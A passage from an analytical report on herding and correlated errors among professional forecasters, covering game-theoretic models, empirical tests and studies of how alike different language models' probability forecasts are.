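w × private signal + (1 − w) × prior expectation, with w = τ/(τ + ν)

where τ is the precision of the signal, ν is the precision of the prior expectation, and precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Here the two precisions are equal, so w is one half.

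If she publishes $1.90, clients who expect honesty will infer that her research pointed to $1.80. But she thinks earnings will most likely be $1.90, so she will look most talented if clients infer that her research pointed to $1.90. An honest analyst with that research would publish $1.95, so she does too. This shades her forecast towards the prior expectation by putting a weight of w², or one quarter, on her own research.

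This works only while the clients believe her. If they know that analysts whose signal is $1.80 publish $1.95, they will infer $1.80 from $1.95, and she gains nothing. She would then want to shade further, and the clients would learn to correct for that too. Any rule that gave each signal its own forecast would fail in the same way, because clients could always infer her signal and she would always want them to infer a different one.

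Only vague forecasts are stable. In the simplest outcome that Ottaviani and Sørensen find, the analyst reveals only whether her research came out above or below the prior expectation. If it came out below, clients form their best estimate from that fact alone, which in this example is about $1.94. An analyst whose research implied $1.80 and one whose research implied $1.95 therefore publish the same figure. The forecasts are no longer biased towards the prior, but they are less accurate than honest ones because they leave out most of what the analyst found.

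The distortion arises because the audience judges talent after the fact, using everything it knows. Her best forecast would be the honest one if clients committed in advance to judging her only by the size of her error, if there were no prior expectation to shade towards, or if her research were perfect. It also matters that she does not know how talented she is. A forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to exaggerate to show it, because more talented forecasters' honest estimates vary more around the prior expectation.

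### Standing out on purpose

Some forecasters compete for a prize. *The Wall Street Journal* has published a separate article about the most accurate economist in its survey, and *Business Week* used to print a photograph and a profile of the winner. Ottaviani and Sørensen model such a contest with a very large number of entrants. The forecaster closest to the outcome wins the whole prize, and entrants who tie share it.

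The same analyst, with an honest forecast of $1.90, must also consider how many rivals would share a win with her. Most rivals forecast close to $2.00, since they all give some weight to the prior expectation. If she moves from $1.90 to $1.89, her chance of being exactly right hardly changes, because probability is nearly flat around its peak, but she would share the prize with noticeably fewer people. She therefore moves away from $2.00 until going any further would lose more from the lower chance of winning than it would gain from sharing with fewer rivals. When everyone reasons like this, each puts a weight of 0.62 on her own research, and the analyst publishes $1.88.

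Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas also give the typical miss for each kind of forecast. I have added the typical miss of an average of ten such forecasts, assuming that each analyst's research errs independently:

| Motive | Forecast when research says $1.80 | Typical miss, one analyst | Typical miss, average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest accuracy | $1.90 | 7.1 cents | 5.2 cents |
| Reputation, clients expect honesty | $1.95 | 7.9 cents | 7.5 cents |
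| Reputation, clients see through shading | $1.94 | 8.3 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Winner-take-all contest | $1.88 | 7.3 cents | 4.3 cents |

Honest analysts are the most accurate individually, but the average of the contestants' forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Honest forecasts all share the prior expectation's error, so their errors correlate at 0.5. Exaggeration lowers the correlation to 0.28, while shading raises it to 0.9, so the average of ten shaded forecasts is hardly better than a single one. Someone who knew all ten research findings could combine them with the prior and typically miss by only 3 cents.

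A reader who knows how forecasters shade or exaggerate their forecasts can reverse the distortion and recover what their research found. But when forecasters reveal only "above" or "below", no correction can recover the lost detail.

Exaggeration improves the average here only because the forecasters have private information to exaggerate. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) shows that forecasters may make different forecasts even without private information. In its model, all forecasters agree on how likely each outcome is. Some clients use forecasts intensively and monitor accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. An employer therefore pays a forecaster for both accuracy and publicity, and the forecasters who named the right figure share the publicity.

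Suppose that 100 forecasters care only about publicity, which is split equally among those who forecast correctly. They all think there is a 40% chance of 2% growth, a 30% chance of 1% and a 30% chance of 3%. If everyone forecast 2%, each would have a 40% chance of one hundredth of the publicity. Someone who switched to 3% would have a 30% chance of all of it. Forecasters would keep switching until 40 forecast 2%, 30 forecast 1% and 30 forecast 3%, when nobody could gain by moving. The forecasts would then be spread in proportion to the probabilities of the outcomes, even though all the forecasters agree on those probabilities.

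When the probabilities are symmetrical, as they are here, the consensus is unbiased. But it is no better than any one forecaster's private belief, because all the forecasters believe the same thing. The more employers reward accuracy, the more the forecasts cluster around 2%, and if they reward nothing else, everyone forecasts exactly 2%. Laster and colleagues call this clustering herding, but no one is suppressing private information, so in the sense used in this report it is only agreement on shared evidence.

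An earlier version of the paper also considers an alternative called the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the card index in which journalists kept telephone numbers. Under this hypothesis, reporters call an economist known as a permanent optimist or pessimist whenever they need that view, whether or not the forecasts come true. In the main model, forecasters must be right at least occasionally to get publicity.

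### What each model predicts

Both low and high spreads of forecasts fit several of these models. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that the spread reveals herding or exaggeration only after one allows for how good the forecasters' information is. They also reject the inference, often made in the press, that forecasters are herding if their forecasts vary less from year to year than outcomes do. Honest forecasts must vary less, because no forecaster can foresee everything. In the retailer example, earnings typically depart from the prior expectation by 10 cents and honest forecasts by only 7.1 cents.

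A better test compares each forecast's distance from the prior expectation with its error. If forecasters exaggerate, forecasts above the prior will on average be too high and those below it too low. If they shade their forecasts toward the prior, outcomes will tend to lie further from it than the forecasts did. Honest forecasts show neither pattern, but the above-or-below forecasts don't either, so they pass this test while concealing most of the forecasters' information.

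The test has weaknesses. It requires knowing what people expected when each forecast came out, and a shock that surprises all forecasters at once can look like bias in each of them. Sincere overconfidence can also make forecasters exaggerate, which produces the same pattern as a contest. *Public Information and Survey Expectations* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2021) finds that forecasters overreact to private information and underreact to public information, and shows that this is consistent with deliberate differentiation.

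Changing what forecasters can see distinguishes some of the motives. Hiding earlier forecasts would stop a cascade, and would stop B copying A in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but an analyst could still shade towards the $2.00 that everyone already expects. Publishing forecasts without names should remove the reputational motive but leave cascades intact, since anonymous forecasts are still informative. In practice, anonymity may have less effect. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite evidence that forecasters in an anonymous survey faced incentives similar to those in named surveys.

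How long agreement lasts is another clue to its cause. Agreement that protects reputations should last longer than agreement that comes from a cascade, because each person still fears being wrong alone. A minor public report can reverse a cascade, however many people have joined.

Reputation models also predict that herding varies with career concerns. Forecasters who do not yet know how good they are would stay close to the group, while those with long records would be more willing to differ. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, looked for this pattern using analysts' time in the job.

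In the publicity model, boldness depends on the employer. A manufacturer that uses forecasts for its own planning should want accuracy, while a one-person consultancy should want attention. Laster and colleagues tested this using forecasts of US growth from 1976 to 1995 in the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*. Forecasts by economists at industrial companies differed from the consensus by 0.37 percentage points on average, and those by independent forecasters differed by 0.82 points. Mitchell and Pearce, in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, also report evidence consistent with independent forecasters making more radical predictions than those at financial institutions. These differences fit the publicity model, but they could also arise if bolder people are more likely to become independent forecasters.

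## What studies of human analysts and economists found

Researchers who test these models can usually see only what forecasters publish, and published agreement alone does not reveal its cause.

*Experts' earning forecasts* shows how hard it is to separate the causes of analysts' shared errors. It covers American, European, British and Japanese stocks from 1987 to 2004, and reports that analysts agreed with each other five to ten times more than with the actual result, which it attributes to herding. If "five times" means that a typical forecast lay five times further from the outcome than from the consensus, the formula for correlated errors gives a correlation of about 0.96 between analysts' errors. Copying could produce that correlation, but so could a recession that none of them foresaw. Their year-ahead forecasts were only about as accurate as assuming no change in earnings, so much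 of what moved earnings probably surprised all of them.

Olsen (1996), in *Implications of Herding Behavior for Earnings Estimation, Risk Assessment, and Stock Returns*, argues that herding narrows the spread of forecasts and raises their mean, and that investors mistake the narrow spread for low risk and the high mean for high future returns.

### A test that allows for shared news

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) introduced a test for herding that works even when analysts share information. They compare each forecast with the consensus at the time of publication and with the outcome. An unbiased forecast is the analyst's median estimate given everything she knows, including the forecasts others have already published, so the outcome is equally likely to be above or below it, whichever side of the consensus the forecast is on.

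Suppose the consensus for the retailer is $2.00 and an analyst's median estimate is $1.90. If she herds and publishes $1.97, earnings will probably come in below her figure. If she exaggerates and publishes $1.80, earnings will probably come in above it. So when herders forecast below the consensus, their forecasts fall short of the outcome less than half the time, and when anti-herders do, more than half the time. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts above the consensus. The test statistic averages the two shares:

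S = ½ × (share of forecasts above the consensus that exceed the outcome + share of forecasts below the consensus that fall short of the outcome)

A value of one half means the forecasts are unbiased, less than one half means herding, and more than one half means anti-herding.

Suppose a broker publishes 200 forecasts, 100 above the consensus and 100 below, and 62 of the high forecasts turn out too high while 56 of the low ones turn out too low. S is (0.62 + 0.56)/2 = 0.59, so the broker exaggerates. If the forecasts are honest but a recession cuts profits everywhere, perhaps 80 of the high forecasts turn out too high and only 20 of the low ones too low. S is then (0.80 + 0.20)/2 = 0.50, because the recession raises one share about as much as it lowers the other. Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to withstand news that arrives during the forecasting period and differences between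 the earnings measure that analysts forecast and the one that researchers use.

One study of stock analysts found no support for herding. The analysts anti-herded, publishing forecasts that overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. The bias was economically large, but smaller when analysts had more information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) applied the same test to German analysts and also found anti-herding.

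S cannot detect a monoculture, because it measures only the gap between what a forecaster believes and what she publishes. Ten analysts who took their estimates from the same faulty model and honestly published small variations on them would score about one half, because the model's error acts like the recession in the example.

### Several tests on the same currency forecasts

Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, show how much a finding of herding depends on the test. They collected forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, made mostly by investment banks between 1994 and 2024. Most of the currencies had around 40 to 50 forecasters at a time.

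One of Allayioti and Garratt's tests, a regression version of the Bernhardt test, checks separately for each forecaster whether the distance between a forecast and the consensus predicts the forecast's error. They found no clear pattern in 51% of cases, anti-herding in 31% and herding in 18%. The share with no clear pattern fell from 63% for forecasts made one month ahead to 42% for those made six months ahead.

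Another test is whether forecasters above the consensus later revise down and those below it revise up. By this test, 86% of cases looked like herding. When Allayioti and Garratt used an older consensus that forecasters were more likely to have seen, the share fell to 44%.

Careless errors alone can produce revisions towards the consensus. Suppose a forecaster and the consensus both put the euro at $1.10, but she publishes $1.15 by mistake and corrects it next time. Her correction looks like a move towards the consensus, even though other forecasts did not influence her. Allayioti and Garratt conclude that their evidence fits differing views, noise and overreaction better than genuine herding. The consensus also predicted exchange rates poorly. One month ahead, its typical error was 30% to 53% larger than that of a forecast of no change.

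*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokers to study stock analysts and reaches the opposite conclusion from Bernhardt and colleagues. A merger can reduce the number of analysts covering a company for reasons that have little to do with the company. In the paper's model, having fewer forecasters widens the spread of forecasts only if each forecaster has an incentive to be close to the others. The mergers gave strong evidence of this incentive. This conclusion relies on the model of how forecasters respond to one another, while the Bernhardt test assumes only that honest forecasts are medians. The Bernhardt test also measures the net effect of all the forecasters' motives, so an incentive to herd could exist but be outweighed by a stronger incentive to differ from the others.

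### Careers, pay and the willingness to differ

Evidence on careers supports the reputational models more directly. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after making inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts that departed from the consensus, even after controlling for accuracy. As one would expect under that threat, inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised more often.

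Changing jobs may also lead analysts to herd. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding by analysts who had moved to a new employer, but no significant effect on accuracy overall.

Analysts who have fallen behind have a reason to take risks. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* treats analysts as competing for places in the "All-star" rankings and for rewards within their firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were losing partway through the competition were more likely than those who were winning to become bolder. The effect was stronger among inexperienced analysts, whom Hong and colleagues found to be cautious on average.

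Employers also treat some departures from the consensus better than others. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) found that accurate analysts were more likely to move up to prestigious brokers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus did better. For analysts covering companies whose shares their employer had underwritten, optimism mattered more and accuracy less. Such an analyst might depart from the consensus to please her employer, so a bold forecast would not show that she was independent.

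Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that economists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as the economists became older and better established. This fits the idea that established economists use forecasts to manage their reputations rather than to report what they expect.

*Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999) found that newsletter writers were more likely to follow the advice of Value Line, a well-known investment research service, if they had a high reputation or low ability, or if newsletters' private information was highly correlated. A writer with a good reputation has more to lose by being wrong alone. This effect of reputation is the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found for experience, but the two findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because experience may bring job security as well as reputation.

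### Whether bold forecasts are more accurate

Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified earnings forecasts from 1989 to 1998 as bold or herding. They called a forecast bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and herding otherwise. For example, if an analyst previously forecast $1.90 and the consensus is $2.00, then $2.05 and $1.85 are bold, and $1.96 is herding.

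Bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to make them if they had been accurate before, worked for large brokers or had more experience, and less likely if they covered many industries. The size of a revision was also more strongly related to the remaining error for herding forecasts than for bold ones, which suggests that herding analysts left out some of what they knew.

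These results do not mean that an analyst could improve by being bolder. An analyst usually goes outside the range between her old forecast and the consensus because she has learned something new, and that information may make the forecast accurate. An analyst classed as herding has also not necessarily suppressed her own information. The fourth analyst in the earlier example, who had visited the shops, did best to move from $1.80 to $1.95, and Clement and Tse's method would class that revision as herding.

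Other studies disagree about whether herding makes forecasts less accurate. Weibels's *A Taxonomy of Analyst Forecasting Behavior* compared analysts' price targets with the range of returns that a machine-learning model predicted. Some analysts roughly agreed with the model, some herded towards the consensus and some deviated aggressively. Analysts herded more when returns were uncertain and their careers were at risk, and herding was associated with lower accuracy. But *Local versus foreign analysts' forecast accuracy* (2021) cites three earlier studies in which herding improved forecasts. *Balancing Act* also finds that herding made forecasts more accurate among unaffiliated analysts, who have less access to private information. The market reacted less to those forecasts, as one would expect if they mostly repeated what investors already knew.

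### An experiment on a forecasting website

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on accuracy because Da and Huang controlled what forecasters could see. They worked with Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Each company's page showed the current consensus and every individual forecast.

Da and Huang first used the site's records of which pages people had opened. Their data covered 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 quarterly results between March 2012 and March 2015. People who had viewed the page put less weight on their own information, and their forecasts were more accurate. But the more people viewed the page, the less accurate the consensus was. Da and Huang attributed the loss to a narrower range of opinions, since the individual forecasts had not become worse.

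People with little information of their own might be more likely to look at others' forecasts, so in 2015 the researchers ran experiments. They chose stocks and users at random, hid the other forecasts and asked for a blind forecast. They then matched each blind forecast with one that another user had made at about the same time while able to see the other forecasts. Individual forecasts were more accurate on average when users could see the others, but the consensus of the blind forecasts was significantly more accurate than the consensus of the matched forecasts.

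After each blind forecast, the site showed the user the page with the consensus and allowed a revision, so Da and Huang could compare the same people's forecasts before and after they saw it. In a pilot with 13 stocks, the blind consensus was more accurate for ten, the revised consensus for two, and they tied on one. If neither were really more accurate, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Estimize began hiding the consensus from all users in November 2015, and its consensus became more accurate over the following year.

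Influential users made the problem worse. Da and Huang measured influence partly by how often other users viewed a person's forecasts. Influential users were no more accurate than others, but when they forecast above or below the consensus, the final consensus moved in the same direction, so their early errors persisted.

Estimize awarded points for beating the Wall Street consensus, on a scale that favoured aggressive forecasts, and its users on average gave their own information more weight than was best for accuracy. The consensus page still made the average of their forecasts less accurate, because even people who exaggerate give some weight to a published number, and when they all use it, its errors enter every forecast. A group can therefore lose accuracy to shared information even when its members anti-herd by the Bernhardt test.

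### How the Blue Chip economists came to agree

Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, followed about 50 economists who forecast US growth for the *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* newsletter. They compared forecasts for 1977 to 1993 with those for 1994 to 2011. The newsletter names each forecaster and publishes the forecasts a month later, so the economists can see one another's figures.

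Agreement among economists increased greatly. For forecasts made 18 months before the end of the target year, the average variance fell from 0.83 to 0.25. Smaller swings in the economy may explain part of the fall, but Ferderer and Freedman put the drop in the volatility of growth at only 27%. Actual growth fell outside the range of 18-month forecasts in two of the 17 earlier years and in nine of the 18 later ones. From 1997 to 2000, even the highest forecast was too low every year.

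The squared error of the 18-month consensus rose from 46% to 71% of the average economist's squared error. The effective number of independent forecasters is roughly one divided by this share, so it fell from about 2.2 to 1.4. The typical error of the consensus rose only from 1.13 to 1.27 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant change. But the error of a simple forecast that growth would repeat the previous year's figure fell from 2.08 to 1.51 points, so the consensus lost most of its advantage over that forecast.

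Ferderer and Freedman suggest several reasons. One is that the forecasters had less to gain from standing out. Since 1981 the most accurate Blue Chip forecaster had received an award with a $5,000 prize, but the sponsors never raised the sum and eventually dropped it, and newspapers paid less attention to the winners. One weakness of this explanation is that the award depended on forecasts made in January for the same year, while the consensus deteriorated most at horizons of 18 months or more.

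Another reason is that economists began sharing computer models. From the mid-1980s, Laurence H. Meyer & Associates gave clients a personal-computer version of its model and encouraged them to start their own forecasts from its figures or from the Blue Chip consensus. The firm won the award in 1993 and 1995, which may have made its approach more popular. Its model focused on demand, so it was poorly suited to the late 1990s, when productivity rose unexpectedly fast. Ferderer and Freedman count shared models as herding, but if their account is right, the Blue Chip panel had a monoculture long before language models existed.

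Their evidence about the causes is mostly anecdotal, as they acknowledge. Large surprises such as the productivity boom and the 2008 financial crisis would also make economists wrong at the same time, even if none had changed their methods. The relationship between disagreement and accuracy gives their argument some support. At horizons of 15 months or more, years in which economists disagreed less had larger consensus errors, although this was statistically significant in only nine of 20 regressions. The link was strongest 23 months ahead, when the economists could first see one another's forecasts for the year in question. At shorter horizons the relationship usually reversed, as it did in the Philadelphia survey.

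### Sorting forecasts by how analysts made them

Drake, Moon and Warren, in *Classifying Forecasts*, used machine learning to infer how analysts arrive at their forecasts. They took 370,771 revisions that 3,399 analysts made within five days of an earnings announcement between 2010 and 2017. They selected 12 signals from a set of 148 public ones, such as sales growth, recent share returns and changes in the consensus. Their program divided the revisions into groups and fitted an equation to each group to estimate how much weight each signal had in the revisions. It then moved each revision to the group whose equation fitted it best, and repeated the process until the groups were stable.

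Analysts' forecasts fell into five main types. Herder forecasts moved almost one for one with the consensus. Contrarian forecasts gave other analysts' signals negative weight. Quant forecasts relied on company accounts and momentum, independent forecasts made little use of any of the public signals, and the rest had no clear pattern. Independent forecasts were the most accurate, followed by herder forecasts, whose average error was about 23% larger. The average contrarian error was about 39% larger than the average independent one.

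Herders contributed less to the consensus than their individual accuracy suggests. In a regression that controlled for company characteristics, adding a herder's forecast improved the consensus as much as adding a contrarian's, although contrarians were individually less accurate. Adding an independent forecast improved it about 60% more than either.

A consensus that combined several types of forecast was also more accurate. For a company with seven analysts and three types of forecast, adding an analyst who used a fourth type was associated with 2.2 times as much improvement in accuracy as adding one who used an existing type. (The paper's introduction gives the difference as 44%, but its worked calculation supports the larger figure.) Forecasts in mixed groups were more dispersed, but among groups with the same number of types, greater dispersion was associated with a less accurate consensus.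 Disagreement therefore appears to help mainly when it comes from different methods.

The types describe forecasts rather than analysts. Among analysts who covered three companies in a quarter, only 6.7% used the same type for all three, compared with about 6% if types were assigned at random in the proportions that Drake and colleagues found. An investor therefore could not build a better consensus by choosing analysts with a record as independents. The herder label also has the identification problem that the Bernhardt test avoids, because analysts who respond in the same way to the same earnings announcement will move with the consensus even if they never look at it.

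### Herding in probability forecasts

In some surveys, economists give a probability for each range of outcomes as well as a single figure. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, by Jia, Keppo and Satopää, models experts who want both to be accurate and to resemble their colleagues. In the model, herding experts centre their distributions too close together and make them too wide. The extra width helps researchers distinguish herding from shared information, which they cannot do from the central figures alone.

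Jia and colleagues applied the model to the surveys of the European Central Bank and the Philadelphia Federal Reserve. They estimated that experts put about 19% of their effort into making similar forecasts. Herding increased from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. These estimates depend on the assumption that experts trade accuracy against similarity as the model describes.

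### Why the findings conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the studies compare forecasts with different benchmarks, so the same forecast can correctly be classed as both herding and anti-herding. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst's previous forecast was $1.80. After reading her colleagues' work, she privately estimates $1.95 and publishes $1.92. Clement and Tse would call this herding, because $1.92 lies between her old forecast and the consensus. It also counts as herding under a test of revisions, because she moved towards the consensus. Under the Bernhardt test it is anti-herding, because $1.92 is further from the consensus than her private estimate.

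Pay and career stage account for some of the remaining differences. A new analyst who could lose her job, an economist with an established name and an Estimize user chasing points have different reasons to follow or depart from the consensus. Findings also change over time. Ferderer and Freedman note that later researchers, using newer data, could not replicate the finding of Laster and colleagues that independent Blue Chip forecasters made more extreme forecasts. Findings also differ by forecast horizon. Blue Chip forecasts for the current year did not show the same deterioration as long-range ones.

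The evidence does not show that professional forecasters generally herd in the strict sense of publishing figures closer to the consensus than their own beliefs. Most results from the Bernhardt test and related tests show anti-herding or no clear pattern. There is better evidence that inexperienced analysts stay closer to the consensus. The Estimize experiment and earlier laboratory experiments found that individuals usually become more accurate when they see others' forecasts. Studies are less consistent on whether this makes the consensus less accurate, but the Estimize experiment, which was randomised and used real earnings, found that it did.

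The size of that damage among Wall Street analysts is unknown because nobody records what they would have forecast without seeing the consensus. Da and Huang could measure it on Estimize only because the site first collected a blind forecast from each person.

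## How alike the forecasts of different language models are

Researchers can collect blind forecasts more easily from language models than from people, because they can put the same question to each model without showing it the others' answers. Any similarity between the forecasts therefore doesn't come from the models copying one another. Measuring that similarity is harder than collecting the forecasts, because good forecasts of the same event should be similar anyway.

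### Three models on 568 questions

The most direct measurement of how alike the models' forecasts are comes from Theodor Spiro's *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved between 2019 and 2025, each with at least 20 human forecasters. The prompt contained the question and its background but no news, and asked for a number between 0 and 1 without an explanation.

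Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, those of GPT-4o and Gemini at 0.75, and those of Claude and Gemini at 0.74, for a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single noisy oracle, and that someone who consults all three learns little more than someone who consults one.

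All three models overestimated the probability of yes on average, Claude by 7 percentage points, GPT-4o by 12 and Gemini by 14. Their Brier scores were 0.161, 0.183 and 0.182, far worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.084.

Spiro's results come from an earlier generation of models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which date from 2024. Spiro used them without the search and lengthy reasoning that current forecasting systems rely on.

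### The outcome that all forecasters share

Spiro's measure also has a flaw that would affect any generation of models. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters independently give it probabilities of 0.40 and 0.62. If the event happens, their errors are −0.60 and −0.38. If it does not, they are +0.40 and +0.62. The two errors have the same sign either way, even though the forecasts are independent, because both are measured against the same outcome.

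Write π for the true chance and σ for the typical size of each forecaster's independent judgement noise:

error = (π − outcome) + judgement noise

The part in brackets is identical for both forecasters and has a variance of π(1 − π). The noise adds a variance of σ² to each error separately. So:

correlation of errors = π(1 − π) / [π(1 − π) + σ²]

With π at 0.5 and σ at 0.15, the correlation is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225), or about 0.92. The table gives the correlation for other values, still assuming independent judgements.

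| Typical judgement noise | True chance 50% | True chance 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 15 percentage points | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 25 percentage points | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Spiro's 0.77 lies within this range, so a correlation of that size does not by itself show that the models share any mistake. The correlation also rises as forecasters improve. Two forecasters who knew the exact probability of every event would make identical errors, so their effective number would be one, even though nobody could forecast better than they do.

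Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the errors of human forecasters, which the paper credits to a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues, and calls the models' correlation three to five times higher. The comparison is valid only if the human range comes from similar yes-or-no events. Even two forecasters who toss coins to choose between 0% and 100% have errors that correlate at 0.5 on events with an even chance. For the correlation to fall to about 0.2, forecasters would each need separate private evidence that is right 95% of the time. A fair comparison would use the correlation between individual people's errors on the same 568 questions.

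We can roughly correct for the events' unpredictability by assuming that the crowd's Brier score of 0.084 measures it. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, so unpredictability alone would make them correlate at about 0.5, but the observed correlation is higher. Subtracting 0.084 from both the variance and the covariance leaves a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the models' judgement errors.

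That estimate could be too low or too high. If the crowd was well short of perfect, the events were more predictable than 0.084 implies, and the models' judgements had more error in common. But people on Metaculus could read the news while a question was open and the models could not, so part of the models' shared error came from missing information rather than judgement.

The bias towards yes is firmer evidence of a shared mistake. Luck in individual outcomes mostly averages out over 568 questions, and a bias of 7 points is about four times its standard error. A correlation coefficient does not capture this bias because it subtracts each model's average error.

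Researchers can avoid the effect of the common outcome by measuring the distance between forecasts, though distance alone cannot separate shared skill from shared error. They can also compare pairs of models with pairs of people on the same questions at the same time. The outcome then adds the same amount to both covariances, so the difference between them shows which pairs share more judgement error. Measuring each model's distance from a market price has a similar problem to using the outcome, because any error in the price enters every model's figure.

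### When a model has already seen the answer

Spiro asked models in 2025 about events from as early as 2019, so some of the outcomes were probably in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27%, on which all three models gave a probability above 95% or below 5% and were right. Without these questions, the mean correlation was 0.78.

That small change offers only limited reassurance, because when all the models have memorized an outcome, all their errors are close to zero, which shrinks the variance and the covariance by about the same proportion and hardly changes the correlation. The Brier scores did change, to between 0.212 and 0.248, close to the 0.25 of an uninformed 50% guess. However, the filter exaggerates the models' weakness because it also removes questions that they confidently got right without having seen the answer.

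Two models' errors become less correlated when the models have memorised different outcomes. If their errors correlate at 0.77 and one model then memorises 30% of the outcomes, the correlation falls to 0.64. If each memorises a different 30%, it falls to 0.44. This contamination can therefore make models look more independent than they will be on events that have not happened yet.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested four Claude models from 2025 and two older models from the Chinese developer Qwen on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, without search. The models' squared errors correlated at 0.42 on questions that resolved before the end of 2024 and at 0.62 on those that resolved after June 2025. The correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.75 among the Claude models, and from 0.32 to 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. Li and colleagues think the models hedge in the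 same way on events they have not seen.

I put little weight on memory as the explanation, since every model scored slightly worse on the older questions than on the newer ones. The split between older and newer questions is also unreliable. Li and colleagues say the newer questions fall after the training data of all the Claude models, but they list a January 2026 cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. By their count, 480 of the roughly 1,150 newer questions resolved before that date.

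The common-outcome problem also affects squared errors. If each event in a series has a 20% chance of happening, and two forecasters independently estimate that chance with noise of 10 percentage points, their squared errors correlate at about 0.9. This is because both forecasters have small errors when an event doesn't happen and large errors when it does.

### Seven models at the World Cup

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before they were played, so the results could not have contaminated the forecasts. This is the closest measurement of how alike the forecasts of 2026 models are. Seven models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Large) each gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, both with and without web search.

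The forecasts of any two models correlated at 0.943 on average, and no pair fell below 0.903. Schröder and colleagues also found an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0044, on a scale where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.69 means they have nothing in common. Averaging the seven forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model's. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, that gain equals the spread of the forecasts around their average, so a model's probabilities typically lay about 4 percentage points from the group's average.

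The correlation between forecasts and the distance between them can both be calculated without knowing the outcome. But forecasts correlate partly because any sensible forecaster gives a strong team a high chance against a weak one. If the true chances vary from match to match by about 20 points, and each forecaster adds independent noise of 5 points, their forecasts will correlate at 0.94. The models' correlation therefore shows that they disagreed little compared with how much the matches differed.

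The bookmakers' odds help show how much of the models' error was avoidable. This Brier score adds up the squared errors for the three outcomes, so a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 0.667. A day before kick-off, the seven models scored between 0.506 and 0.546. Two hours before kick-off, Gemini with search scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. Averaging the seven models' forecasts removed less than 1% of their squared error, which implies that their errors had a correlation, in Spiro's sense, of about 0.99. Since the best model did as well as the bookmakers, most of that correlation must come from the unpredictability of football.

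Before the tournament, the models also named the winners of the 12 groups. Run with and without search and with two styles of prompt, they gave 28 sets of answers, and 91% of the picks were right. All 28 sets had Portugal winning Group K, but Colombia won it. Schröder and colleagues point out that agreement did not guarantee correctness. But the Group K result is weak evidence of a shared misjudgement, because anyone who has to name one team will name the favourite, and at least one of 12 favourites will usually fail to win its group.

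Web search did not make the models' forecasts more alike. The distance between them was 0.0045 without search and 0.0043 with it, a difference well within chance. This is a little surprising, because betting odds appeared far more often in the models' explanations when they could search, and shared odds could have pulled the forecasts together. The forecasts may already have been so close that they had little room to converge.

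Models from different companies vary in how similar their forecasts are. Using the same distance measure on Metaculus questions, Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4's were further away.

Some of the likeness probably reflects growing skill. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Jeddi and colleagues that the more accurate a model's forecasts were, the more they correlated with those of human crowds. Forecasters who all get close to the truth will also be close to each other. But models do not simply reproduce the crowd. *TimeSeek* (2026) reports that the absolute errors of ten models correlated at only 0.19 to 0.41 with those of a prediction market.

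### Choosing the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare models' errors without counting agreement on the right answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took only the questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option.

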